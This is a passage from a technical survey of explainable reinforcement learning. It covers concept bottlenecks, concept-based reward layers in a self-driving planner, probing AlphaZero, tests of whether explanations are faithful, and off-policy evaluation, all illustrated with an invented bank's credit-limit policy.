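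All five of these papers on leakage tested their methods on image classifiers, not policies. SCoBots mostly avoid leakage because fixed formulas calculate their relations. LICORICE freezes the concept predictor while it trains the action selector, so training for reward can't add extra information to the concepts. However, Galliamov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training the two models in sequence still allows leakage. Raman and colleagues pass on the concept predictor's raw, unrounded scores to preserve information. Their policies with learned concepts can therefore distinguish states that the theory merges, and some of their reward may come from leakage.

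A bank could check its policy by taking accounts whose concepts are all correct, rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1, and counting how many actions change. Some changes would be harmless, because a policy may sensibly treat a 60 per cent chance of job loss differently from a 99 per cent one. But if the accounts whose actions change differ from the others mostly in credit use, the "lost their job" score probably also carries information about credit use.

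## Concepts in value and reward functions

Named concepts can explain a score as well as an action. Suppose the invented bank's policy scores every possible limit change and makes the one with the highest score. If the scores depend only on named concepts, a credit officer can see why holding the limit scored higher than raising it. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) built a layer of this kind for a self-driving car, called a Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). It is the successor to PW-Net, which used prototypes. *Nature* published the final version in September 2026.

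### Replacing the reward layer

The car's planner, from the robotaxi company Motional, proposes a set of possible paths, scores each one and follows the best. Engineers trained it by inverse reinforcement learning. This method starts with recorded behaviour, in this case human driving, and looks for a reward that would account for it. A common approach assumes that people choose better paths more often, with probabilities that depend on the scores r:

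P(path) = exp r(path) / Σ exp r(path′)

The sum runs over all the proposed paths. Three paths with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Training adjusts the network until the paths that people drove become likely. Adding 100 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores, like PW-Net's, only rank the choices and are not forecasts.

In the original planner, a final reward layer turned the network's internal vector z for each path into a score. CW-Net puts two parts in its place:

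c = g(z)

r = h(c)

The concept classifier g estimates how likely each concept is to apply, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new reward layer h receives only these estimates, and the rest of the planner stays frozen. Engineers train g and h to predict labelled concepts and to reproduce the original planner's decisions. The training data had 130 million driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

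The invented bank could do the same with a reward learned from the past decisions of its best credit officers. Here are two concepts and a simple reward layer for one account:

| Choice | Strains the customer's budget (S) | Customer will use the credit (U) | Score: 10U − 20S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 0.6 | 0.9 | −3 |
| Hold | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |

Raising the credit limit gains 4 points over holding it because the customer would use the credit, but loses 10 because it would strain their budget. Each choice needs its own concept values, because the reward layer would give raising and holding the same score if their values were the same.

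The new layers reduce the car's driving performance only slightly. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an article by one of the paper's senior authors, puts the difference between CW-Net and leading planners at less than 1 per cent.

### Three tests on a track

The researchers put CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver on a private track. They used an early, experimental planner with known gaps, which made surprising behaviour more likely.

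In one test, the car stopped for parked cars. This time the concept classifier ran alongside the original planner, reading the planner's internal vector without affecting the score. The display could therefore show which concepts accompanied the stop, but those concepts did not contribute to it.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which ruled out the driver's explanation. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data, but removing the cone didn't confirm this. The unit for that concept may respond to something else about that stretch of track that often came before a stop in the training data. Setting the unit to zero would show whether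 it caused the stop, and driving the car to other places where the unit is active would help show what it responds to.

In the third test, the car stopped every time it came near a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responsible. However, the "close to cyclist" reading was low, so the driver became more careful. A later analysis found that the planner had chosen unsafe paths and that a backup braking system had stopped the car. *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, The Rundown's newsletter report on the *Nature* paper, adds that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist but the experimental planner was not set up to receive that information.

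This is the most useful of the three results, because the car's behaviour gave no hint of the fault. A bank could easily make the driver's mistake. Suppose a shield blocks any raise after two missed payments, but the policy still recommends raises for these customers every month. The bank's records will show no such raises, so a validator might conclude that the policy has learned to be cautious. The bank should record what the policy chose before the shield acted.

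In the cyclist test, the label "close to cyclist" is also odd if the planner receives no information about cyclists. A unit that takes the planner's internal vector as input could then give a high reading only because of something that tends to accompany cyclists, such as slow traffic.

### Predicting what the car will do

The researchers also ran online studies to test whether the concepts help people predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown reports that one study in the *Nature* version had 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using data from 99 people who had passed attention checks. The 2024 preprint reported 120 participants. In the *Nature* studies, people who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events.

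Comparing concepts with speed and steering is a fairer test than comparing an explanation with nothing, because both groups had some information. However, a person was driving the car in the public-road recordings used in the 99-person study, so those recordings test how people understand the planner's output, not how they would supervise a self-driving car. Nobody has shown that the display prevents crashes. According to The Rundown's summary of the researchers' project page, CW-Net is a proof of concept tested on one type of planner in a limited number of situations, and drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

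### Whether the concepts mean what their names suggest

MIT News quotes Kenny as calling CW-Net "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". This is true in one sense, because information can affect a path's score only through the concept units. The parallel version used for the parked cars doesn't have this property.

But a unit can determine the score without reliably detecting the concept it is named after. In the preprint, the concept classifier had a mean accuracy of 54 per cent and a precision of 23 per cent. Precision is the share of positive signals that are correct, so when a unit signalled its concept, the concept was absent about three times out of four. The supplement to the *Nature* paper also shows classification errors, according to The Rundown. MIT News says the large dataset made the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's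 figures.

Low precision is less damaging for rare concepts. If a cyclist is nearby in 1 per cent of scenes, a signal that is right 23 per cent of the time still picks out scenes where a cyclist is 23 times more likely than usual. That is useful to an engineer looking for faults, but not accurate enough for a bank writing refusal letters. If a unit labelled "strains the customer's budget" lowered the score for 1,000 customers with the same precision, 770 of them would get a letter that correctly named the unit behind the decision but was wrong about their finances.

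The reward layer receives information about a path only through the concept units, so it is also unclear why the car drives nearly as well as before when the classifier predicts the concepts poorly. Perhaps the classifier is accurate on the few concepts that matter most for driving. The other possibility is leakage, in which the units carry information besides the concepts they are meant to represent. Training encourages leakage because it optimizes the units to reproduce the original planner's decisions as well as to match the labels. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the reward layer the correct concept labels instead of the classifier's estimates. If the car then drove much worse, the units must have been carrying other information.

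### Putting concepts into the reward during training

*State2Explanation*, by Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), introduces concepts while the agent is still learning, whereas CW-Net adds them to a planner that already works. It trains a model to match each state-action pair with a short explanation based on concepts. During the agent's training, these matches help determine when it gets extra reward. Afterwards, the same model chooses explanations to show to people. In Connect Four and a simulated moon landing, agents learned faster with the extra reward, and people performed better at the task after seeing the explanations.

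Here the concepts affect what the policy learns, but its decisions do not have to pass through them. A trained policy could choose an action for one reason while the matching model displays a different one, so the explanations lack the guarantee that CW-Net offers.

Extra rewards can also change which policy is best. Suppose the invented bank adds a reward of 5 a month for every customer who stays within their budget, and that raising the limit on the original account would push the customer over budget. Holding the limit forever would then be worth 100 + 5/(1 − 0.9) = 150, compared with 120 for raising it, so the best policy would be to hold. The bank may want this, but it should be a deliberate choice and not a side effect of making the policy easier to train or explain.

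The bank can give hints without changing the best policy by assigning each state a number Φ and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over a long run the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which doesn't depend on the policy. With Φ = 50 for customers within their budget and 0 for the rest, holding adds −5 every month, for a discounted total of −50. Raising adds −50 at once and nothing afterwards. Both values fall by 50, so raising is still worth 20 more than holding.

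### Finding concepts in a trained network

Researchers can also look for concepts in a network without changing it. They train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a concept from the network's activations. The concept classifier in the parked-cars test was in effect a probe.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probes the network in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The full program also searches ahead through possible moves, but the paper studies only the network, which has 20 main layers that each output 16,384 numbers.

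They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, which has hand-written formulas for things like king safety and mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player has both bishops. For each concept and layer, they fitted a linear probe to 100,000 positions from human games:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the layer's output and w is a list of weights, and a penalty pushes most of these weights to zero. They then tested the probe on 30,000 new positions. For concepts that take a range of values, they scored the probe by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0.

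The probe has to be simple because the network's activations are computed from the board, and a sufficiently powerful probe could use them to compute almost any concept, even in an untrained network. A linear probe mostly finds concepts the network has already computed. McGrath and colleagues also ran probes on the raw board, on a network with random weights and on random labels to see how much the trained network added.

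Many concepts became predictable after about 32,000 training steps, and usually in the first ten layers. For Stockfish's overall score, r² rose above 0.75, meaning the squared errors were less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network appears to look at least one move ahead without the search. Other concepts remained hard to predict, especially those about pawns. Some, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, were easier to predict from early layers than from later ones. A bank that probed only the last layer of its policy could miss a concept that the network had used in an earlier layer and then discarded.

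McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Most were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such exchanges because its search handles them separately, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them to some extent.

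### Relating the value estimate to concepts

A probe predicts a concept from the network. McGrath and colleagues also did the reverse and predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from human concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for the position, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The first concepts were the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the piece values in chess books, although nobody had given them to AlphaZero.

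They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, each on a standard scale. Material, the total worth of a player's pieces, and space had measurable weights after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, watched games between versions of the network from different stages of training. He noticed better handling of material between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and better judgement of king safety between 32,000 and 64,000. His account broadly agrees with the weights, which suggests that the weights reflect real changes in how AlphaZero plays.

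This regression is a surrogate for a value function. A bank could use it to quickly summarize what its profit estimates tend to rise and fall with, and could refit it after each retraining to see whether the weights had shifted. But the weights describe associations, so missed payments could get a large weight even if the network ignores them, just as they could in the bank's one-line surrogate.

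### Present or used

The same problem affects probes. In the earlier example, the network looks only at credit use, and of the 1,000 accounts, 200 are above its 80 per cent cut-off, 200 have a missed payment and 185 have both. A probe for missed payments could read the network's signal for high credit use instead. It would be right about 185 of the 200 accounts with a missed payment and 785 of the 800 without. The average of those two rates is 95 per cent, or 0.91 on McGrath and colleagues' scale, even though missed payments have no effect on the network's decision. Testing the probe on new accounts wouldn't expose the mistake, because high credit use and missed payments go together there as well.

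Editing the missed payments in an account's record would expose it, because neither the probe's output nor the decision would change. In chess, such edits are often impossible. In a preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its king to check. Making that queen safe from capture would also change whether the king is in check, along with many other things about the position.

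The alternative is to edit the numbers inside the network. This can reveal a different problem, where a network has a concept but doesn't use it. Suppose one layer of the invented policy outputs two numbers, z = (1, 2). A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) reads job loss from them perfectly, and the next layer calculates the score for a raise with weights (0.8, −0.6):

| | z | Job-loss reading: 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ | Score for a raise: 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ |
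|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 2) | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| After the edit | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 | −0.4 |

The edit subtracts 2.2 times the probe's weights from z, which removes all the information about job loss that the probe can detect. The score stays the same, so this score did not depend on that information, even though z contained it.

McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the later layers may then produce nonsense. A changed decision is therefore better evidence if it changes in the way the concept predicts. For example, if reducing the job-loss reading makes the policy raise limits, that supports the label, but if the policy starts choosing at random, the edit may just have broken something. An unchanged decision isn't conclusive in a large network either, because another part may hold a copy of the information.

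### Editing a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) combined probing with editing. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it was not given a separate model for predicting the effects of its moves, yet it behaves as if it plans ahead.

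Good play alone doesn't prove that the agent plans, because the agent could have learned many reactions to familiar positions. Bush and colleagues first decided which concepts a planning agent would need, then looked for them inside the network. They found representations of plans for pushing particular boxes to particular targets. When they altered these representations, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. They describe this as the first evidence from a model-free agent's internals, rather than its behaviour, that such agents can learn to plan.

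This is stronger evidence than the AlphaZero probes provide, because the edits connect the concept to what the agent does. But it comes from one kind of network in one puzzle, where anyone can see whether a box went to the predicted square. The procedure would still be valuable to a bank. Suppose a probe could read from the invented policy's network that the policy was likely to cut a customer's limit in three months. A validator could compare the reading with later decisions, then edit the representation behind it and check whether today's decision changes. If it does, the expected cut is part of the reason for today's decision, and no list of the account's current features would have revealed that.

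### Concepts that people have no name for

A probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that human players don't already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same position, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal numbers that separates them:

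minimise ‖v‖₁ so that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ comes from the preferred line and zₜ⁻ from the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. (As printed, a v made up entirely of zeros meets these conditions, so the working version presumably requires a positive gap.)

Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They collected positions that fit each concept and used some to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which had chosen the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of such positions. They kept a concept only if this student improved on positions it hadn't seen. Requiring such low initial agreement removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games could reproduce them just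 as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tackled new puzzles based on the same concepts. A correct answer meant the move AlphaZero would play:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
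| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have tested this. The researchers did make such a comparison for the computer student, which learned a concept faster from positions that matched it than from random ones.

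The teaching results suggest that the positions have something in common that others can learn. They don't show that AlphaZero uses the direction v to choose its moves. Showing that would again require an edit. The concepts have no agreed names, and Schut and colleagues describe them only tentatively. One concept involves improving the position of the pieces to prepare for an unusual long-term sacrifice.

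A bank could use a similar search to find groups of accounts that its policy treats in ways no credit officer would expect, then show examples to its staff. The bank should be slower than a chess player to adopt what it finds, because it might wait years to learn whether an unfamiliar lending pattern reflects real insight or a flaw in its simulator. A grandmaster who doubts an idea can analyse it with an engine and play it out in an afternoon.

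## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

If the invented bank tells a customer that it refused a raise because of a missed payment, it is making a claim about its policy that can be false. Anyone who can run the policy can test the claim by editing the payment record and seeing whether the decision changes. Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps in a similar way by moving objects in Atari games. Researchers now use several standard tests, but a false explanation can pass any one of them.

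### Agreement with the policy

The simplest test of a surrogate is fidelity. Qian and colleagues measure it as the percentage of states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent, so the result depends heavily on which states the tester chooses. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) recorded an agent playing Flappy Bird, in which the player taps to keep a bird in the air. The agent did nothing about ten times as often as it flapped. A surrogate that never flaps would therefore have a fidelity of about 91 per cent, even though its bird would crash.

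An explanation can also match a policy's decisions on recorded states but give the wrong reason for them. The bank's missed-payment surrogate agreed with the credit-use network on 970 of 1,000 recorded accounts, because high credit use and missed payments usually occur together. If the bank instead builds 1,000 accounts, with 250 for each combination of high or low credit use and a missed payment or none, the surrogate and the network agree on only 500. The bank should report the two agreement rates separately, and it has to leave out combinations that no real account could have.

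### Changing the inputs an explanation names

A deletion test replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first. The results of both tests depend on the replacement value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier and found that their ranking on the deletion test changed with the replacement value.

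Two ways of measuring an input's importance can provably disagree, even for a linear model. For example, if an account's score is 2A + B, with A = 1 and B = 5, setting A to zero lowers the score by 2 and setting B to zero lowers it by 5, so B looks more important. But the same amount of noise changes the score twice as much when added to A as when added to B, so by that measure A looks more important. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80 per cent of its score came from pictures so heavily altered that they no longer resembled normal ones.

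*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) found the same sensitivity in policies. Saliency methods tended to do well when the test altered the screen in the same way the method did. In one version of the test, random maps beat every real method on two of the four games. The best method also depended on the output being explained. SARFA was better for the advantage of the chosen action, while blacking out patches was better for the value of the state. A bank would therefore need to test explanations of a raise separately from explanations of a profit forecast.

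An explanation can also score well by selecting parts of the input that produce the right output through different internal features from those the model originally used. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, adjusted maps to maximise their insertion score on image classifiers. When they then disabled the internal features that had supported the original prediction, about 80 per cent of the score remained.

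Another test checks only that the contributions add up to the change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to produce such contributions pass it trivially. Both earlier Shapley calculations for a refused account would pass, although one put part of the blame on a missed payment that the network ignores.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Huber and colleagues ran this test on Atari agents and found that Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little when they randomized the output layer. The formula for these maps adds up changes in the scores of all actions. Counting only the chosen action made the maps far more sensitive to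 that layer.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise passes this test easily, because two noisy maps never look alike. Running a method twice on the unchanged network would catch most noise. A correct explanation can also appear to fail the test. If the first layer of the invented network discards missed payments, the later layers can't recover them, so missed payments should have zero influence both before and after someone randomises the later layers. The test is useful for rejecting a method but not for ranking the methods that pass.

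### Small changes and retraining

Xiong and colleagues measure stability by dividing the relative change in an explanation by the relative change in the input, and taking the largest ratio among similar inputs. For example, if credit use rises from 50 to 51 per cent and its contribution rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the input has changed by 2 per cent and the contribution by 50 per cent, so the ratio is 25.

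An explanation that is identical for every account would get a perfect score of zero. Some instability is also correct, since the reason for a decision should change when an account crosses the 80 per cent cut-off. *STACHE* (2025) maps the region of nearby states in which a policy keeps the same action. In a simulated taxi game, training shrank this region for picking up a passenger, which works only in the right place, and enlarged it for driving. A bank could allow for correct changes by comparing explanations only between similar accounts in the same region.

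Retraining a policy can change how far its actions depend on its stated reasoning, as well as how that reasoning is worded. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured this dependence in three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The effects were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so a single run could have supported opposite conclusions depending on the seed. Two networks can also make the same choices for different reasons, and their explanations should then differ. The bank would have to repeat its tests for every new version of the policy.

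### Predicting what the policy will do

An explanation should help people predict the policy's next action. The tester shows people several states, gives the explanation to only some of the people, and compares how accurately the two groups predict the action. The states should differ from the one explained, or the explanation may give away the answer.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions both to correct written explanations and to score them. In its system, FAX, a language model drafts an explanation using tools such as SHAP. FAX then splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the policy. If one claim is that the policy made a pickaxe to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron and see whether the action changes. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that the policy's behavior contradicts,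 and omits or qualifies the rest.

The researchers tested FAX on three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One policy seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. For each explanation, the language model that drafts FAX's explanations also wrote five predictions about edited states, and the researchers ran the policy to check them. Over 41 scenarios, 46 per cent of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20 per cent for the best alternative. Replacing FAX's tests with a general instruction to reflect on the draft reduced this to 18 per cent, so the improvement came from testing the claims, not from rewriting them.

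The 0.46 is useful for comparing methods under the same evaluator, but Kim and colleagues warn that it is not the share of true statements in an explanation. Each explanation determines its own tests, so one that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests. The benchmark favours FAX to some extent because both work by editing states. No people took part in the evaluation.

Observers can also predict well without learning anything from the explanation. On standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, above FAX's 0.70, because it could guess what a sensible model would do. The researchers then retrained each model without its most important input. The unaided language model fell to 0.60 in the paper's table, or 0.68 in its text, while FAX scored 0.71. Credit officers could make similar guesses about a credit-limit policy,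 so a bank's test should include accounts on which the policy does something they wouldn't expect.

### Why accepted tests disagree

Suppose the invented policy adds 4 points towards a refusal if a customer has missed a payment or is in arrears, and 3 points if their credit use is high. A customer with all three problems scores 7. Here are two possible reasons for the refusal:

| Reason given | Score if this is the only problem | Fall in score if this problem is removed |
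|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 4 | 0 |
| High credit use | 3 | 3 |

The missed payment ranks above credit use when we test whether a reason is enough to support a refusal (sufficiency), but below it when we remove the reason to test whether the refusal depends on it (dependence). Neither result is wrong, because the words "missed payment" don't specify which of the two is being claimed.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, identify this as the general cause. They rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and found that the criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. They also built a four-input model for which three accepted criteria each rank a different explanation highest. They advise choosing the criterion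 that fits the explanation's purpose.

Their main case is a method for writing credit refusal letters, proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, that ranks reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together, while delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation gives each of the first two factors 2, so a letter listing two reasons would include only delinquency and inquiries. If the credit-use figure was wrong, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, but the letter would give the customer no reason to check it.

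Ranking reasons by the effect of removing each one would fix this letter but fail in the earlier example, where removing the missed payment has no effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking method open, but favour comparing a refused customer with someone close to the approval line, as one of the methods in the official commentary does.

XRL-Bench, an early benchmark, shows how much the choice of test can matter. It compares seven attribution methods on up to six games, using four measures of fidelity and one of stability. On pole balancing, the method TabularSHAP ranked first on both fidelity measures that replace inputs with zeros, but sixth and fifth on the two that add noise. Xiong and colleagues developed TabularSHAP, which explains a tree-based surrogate instead of the network. It still helped engineers at the games company NetEase find a software bug that made a character's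 special move appear unavailable.

XRL-Bench includes no tests with people. Later work has moved towards checking what people or language models can predict from an explanation, as Kim and colleagues do with their Crafter benchmark.

### Whether explanations help people

In the user studies of PW-Net and CW-Net, people predicted what an agent would do. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

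People who saw a video from the agent's training that showed a similar situation chose correctly 53 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 35 per cent with a forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps, mostly because only the agent trained to lose a life had negative rewards. It was 29 per cent with a description of the next action and 23 per cent with SARFA's saliency maps. SARFA had helped chess players solve puzzles, so an explanation that helps with one task may not help with another.

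Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding of the action descriptions at 3.50 out of 5 and of the videos at 3.56, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points between the two methods. The study had only four questions per method, and some participants found the explanations confusing.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, measured the decisions of 705 people. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight out of ten. These are the shares of correct decisions:

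| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts people could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, the concepts gave no reliable overall improvement over the model's answer alone. They did help when the model was wrong, raising accuracy from 55 to 68 per cent in the version where people couldn't change the concepts. For sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were reliably better than no help.

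About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86 per cent, reliably better than accuracy with the answer alone. The remaining participants may just have been more motivated, although excluding people who never changed the concepts made no difference for emails.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts, and actively use them. The concept "lost their job" would therefore suit a credit officer better than "strains the customer's budget", which is more a matter of opinion. However, both tasks were single classifications, whereas a credit-limit policy makes a series of decisions whose results take months to appear.

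### How a false explanation can do more harm than none

A careful reviewer who has no explanation knows that something is missing and may look further, but a convincing false explanation removes the reason to look. Suppose officers at the invented bank review 200 proposed raises, of which 20 are mistakes. With no explanations, they investigate every account and stop 12 of the mistakes. With explanations that cite each customer's good payment record, which the policy ignores, they investigate only 50 accounts and stop 3 mistakes, so 9 more bad raises go through.

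A false explanation can also lead engineers to fix the wrong part of the system, as might have happened with the driver who blamed a traffic cone. Fluent writing makes this more likely. FAX's drafts scored 0.99 for fluency but 0.17 for faithfulness before it tested their claims.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can mislead people in a consistent direction. When people saw SARFA's maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four Ms. Pac-Man goals. People who felt very confident after reading a description of the next action were right only 21 per cent of the time. But Towers and colleagues did not test a group without explanations, so their study can't show how those people would have done without one.

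### A test protocol

The bank should first write down exactly what the explanation claims. For a refusal letter, the claim might be that the policy would have been likely to grant the raise if the named factors had been close to the approval line. It can then run these tests, where the thresholds are invented examples:

| Test | Accounts | The explanation fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, for surrogates | 1,000 recorded, 1,000 that the surrogate's own decisions lead to in a simulator, and 1,000 built from rare combinations | Agreement is below 95% in any group |
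| Changing inputs | 500 recorded refusals and 500 from rare groups, each with two plausible replacement values | Changing all the named factors reverses under 90% of refusals, or changing the others reverses over 5%, with either replacement |
| Randomising all the weights | 200 recorded | The main reason stays the same on over half the accounts, or differs between two runs on the unchanged policy |
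| Stability | 500 pairs of nearly identical accounts that the policy treats alike | The main reason differs in over 5% of pairs |
| Prediction by credit officers | 40 edited accounts, half of them with decisions that officers find surprising | Officers with the explanation are less than 5 percentage points more accurate than those with none, or than those with another account's explanation |

Giving some officers another account's explanation checks whether the content helps, or whether any plausible text would do.

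Someone who didn't build the explanation should set the thresholds before seeing any results, and the test should use accounts that the developers haven't seen. The thresholds should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, so an explanation used in a refusal letter would need stricter ones than an explanation used to find bugs. If the explanation fails, the bank should withdraw the claim or narrow it, for example to customers with no missed payments, and test the narrower claim on new accounts. Trying different replacement values until the original claim passes wouldn't show that the claim is true.

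## Estimating a policy's value from past data

An explanation of the invented bank's policy can pass all these tests even if the policy loses money. The bank would like to use its records to find out whether it does before launch. It can back-test a model that predicts defaults by running the model on last year's accounts and counting how many of the predicted defaults happened. This works because the predictions did not change what the customers did.

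Off-policy evaluation means estimating a new policy's value from data recorded under an older one, called the behaviour policy. A policy's actions change what customers do, and the records cover only what followed the behaviour policy's actions. If the bank left a limit unchanged in March and the new policy would have raised it, the account would have been different from April onwards under the new policy.

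### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy favours. Suppose the old policy raised the limit on 20 of 100 similar accounts and held it on the other 80, and the new policy would raise with a probability of 60 per cent. Each raised account gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each held account gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the raised accounts returned 120 each and the held ones 100, the estimate is:

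(20 × 3 × 120 + 80 × 0.5 × 100)/100 = 112

This is what the new policy would earn if it made only this one decision. For a series of decisions, the weight of account i is the product of the ratios for every step, and the estimate is the average weighted return over all N accounts:

wᵢ = Π [π_new(aₜ|sₜ)/π_old(aₜ|sₜ)]

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢGᵢ

Here Gᵢ is the account's discounted return. The estimate is right on average if the old policy's probabilities are correct, the records include every action the new policy might take, and the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the old decisions and the results.

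The product causes problems over longer periods. Suppose the new policy is deterministic, and the old policy had a 1/2 chance of picking the same action each month. The chance that an account matches the new policy for all twelve months is (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. About two of 10,000 accounts would match, each with a weight of 4,096, and the rest would have a weight of zero.

Even if the new policy would earn 86 per account over the year and every matching account earned exactly that, the estimate would be 35 with one match, 70 with two and 106 with three. There is about a 9 per cent chance of no matches, which would make the estimate zero.

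Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

V̂ = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate is then 86 whenever at least one account matches. This introduces some bias, which shrinks as the data grow, and the result here is still an average of about two customers. A per-decision version weights each month's reward only by the ratios up to that month, so 5,000 accounts contribute to the estimate for the first month, about 156 to the sixth, and still only about two to the twelfth.

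### Effective sample size and overlap

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. A common formula is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 3.2 for five records with weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. When the new policy is deterministic, a simpler measure is the number of records with a weight above zero.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applies this count to a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment the policy recommended. Their stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13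 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

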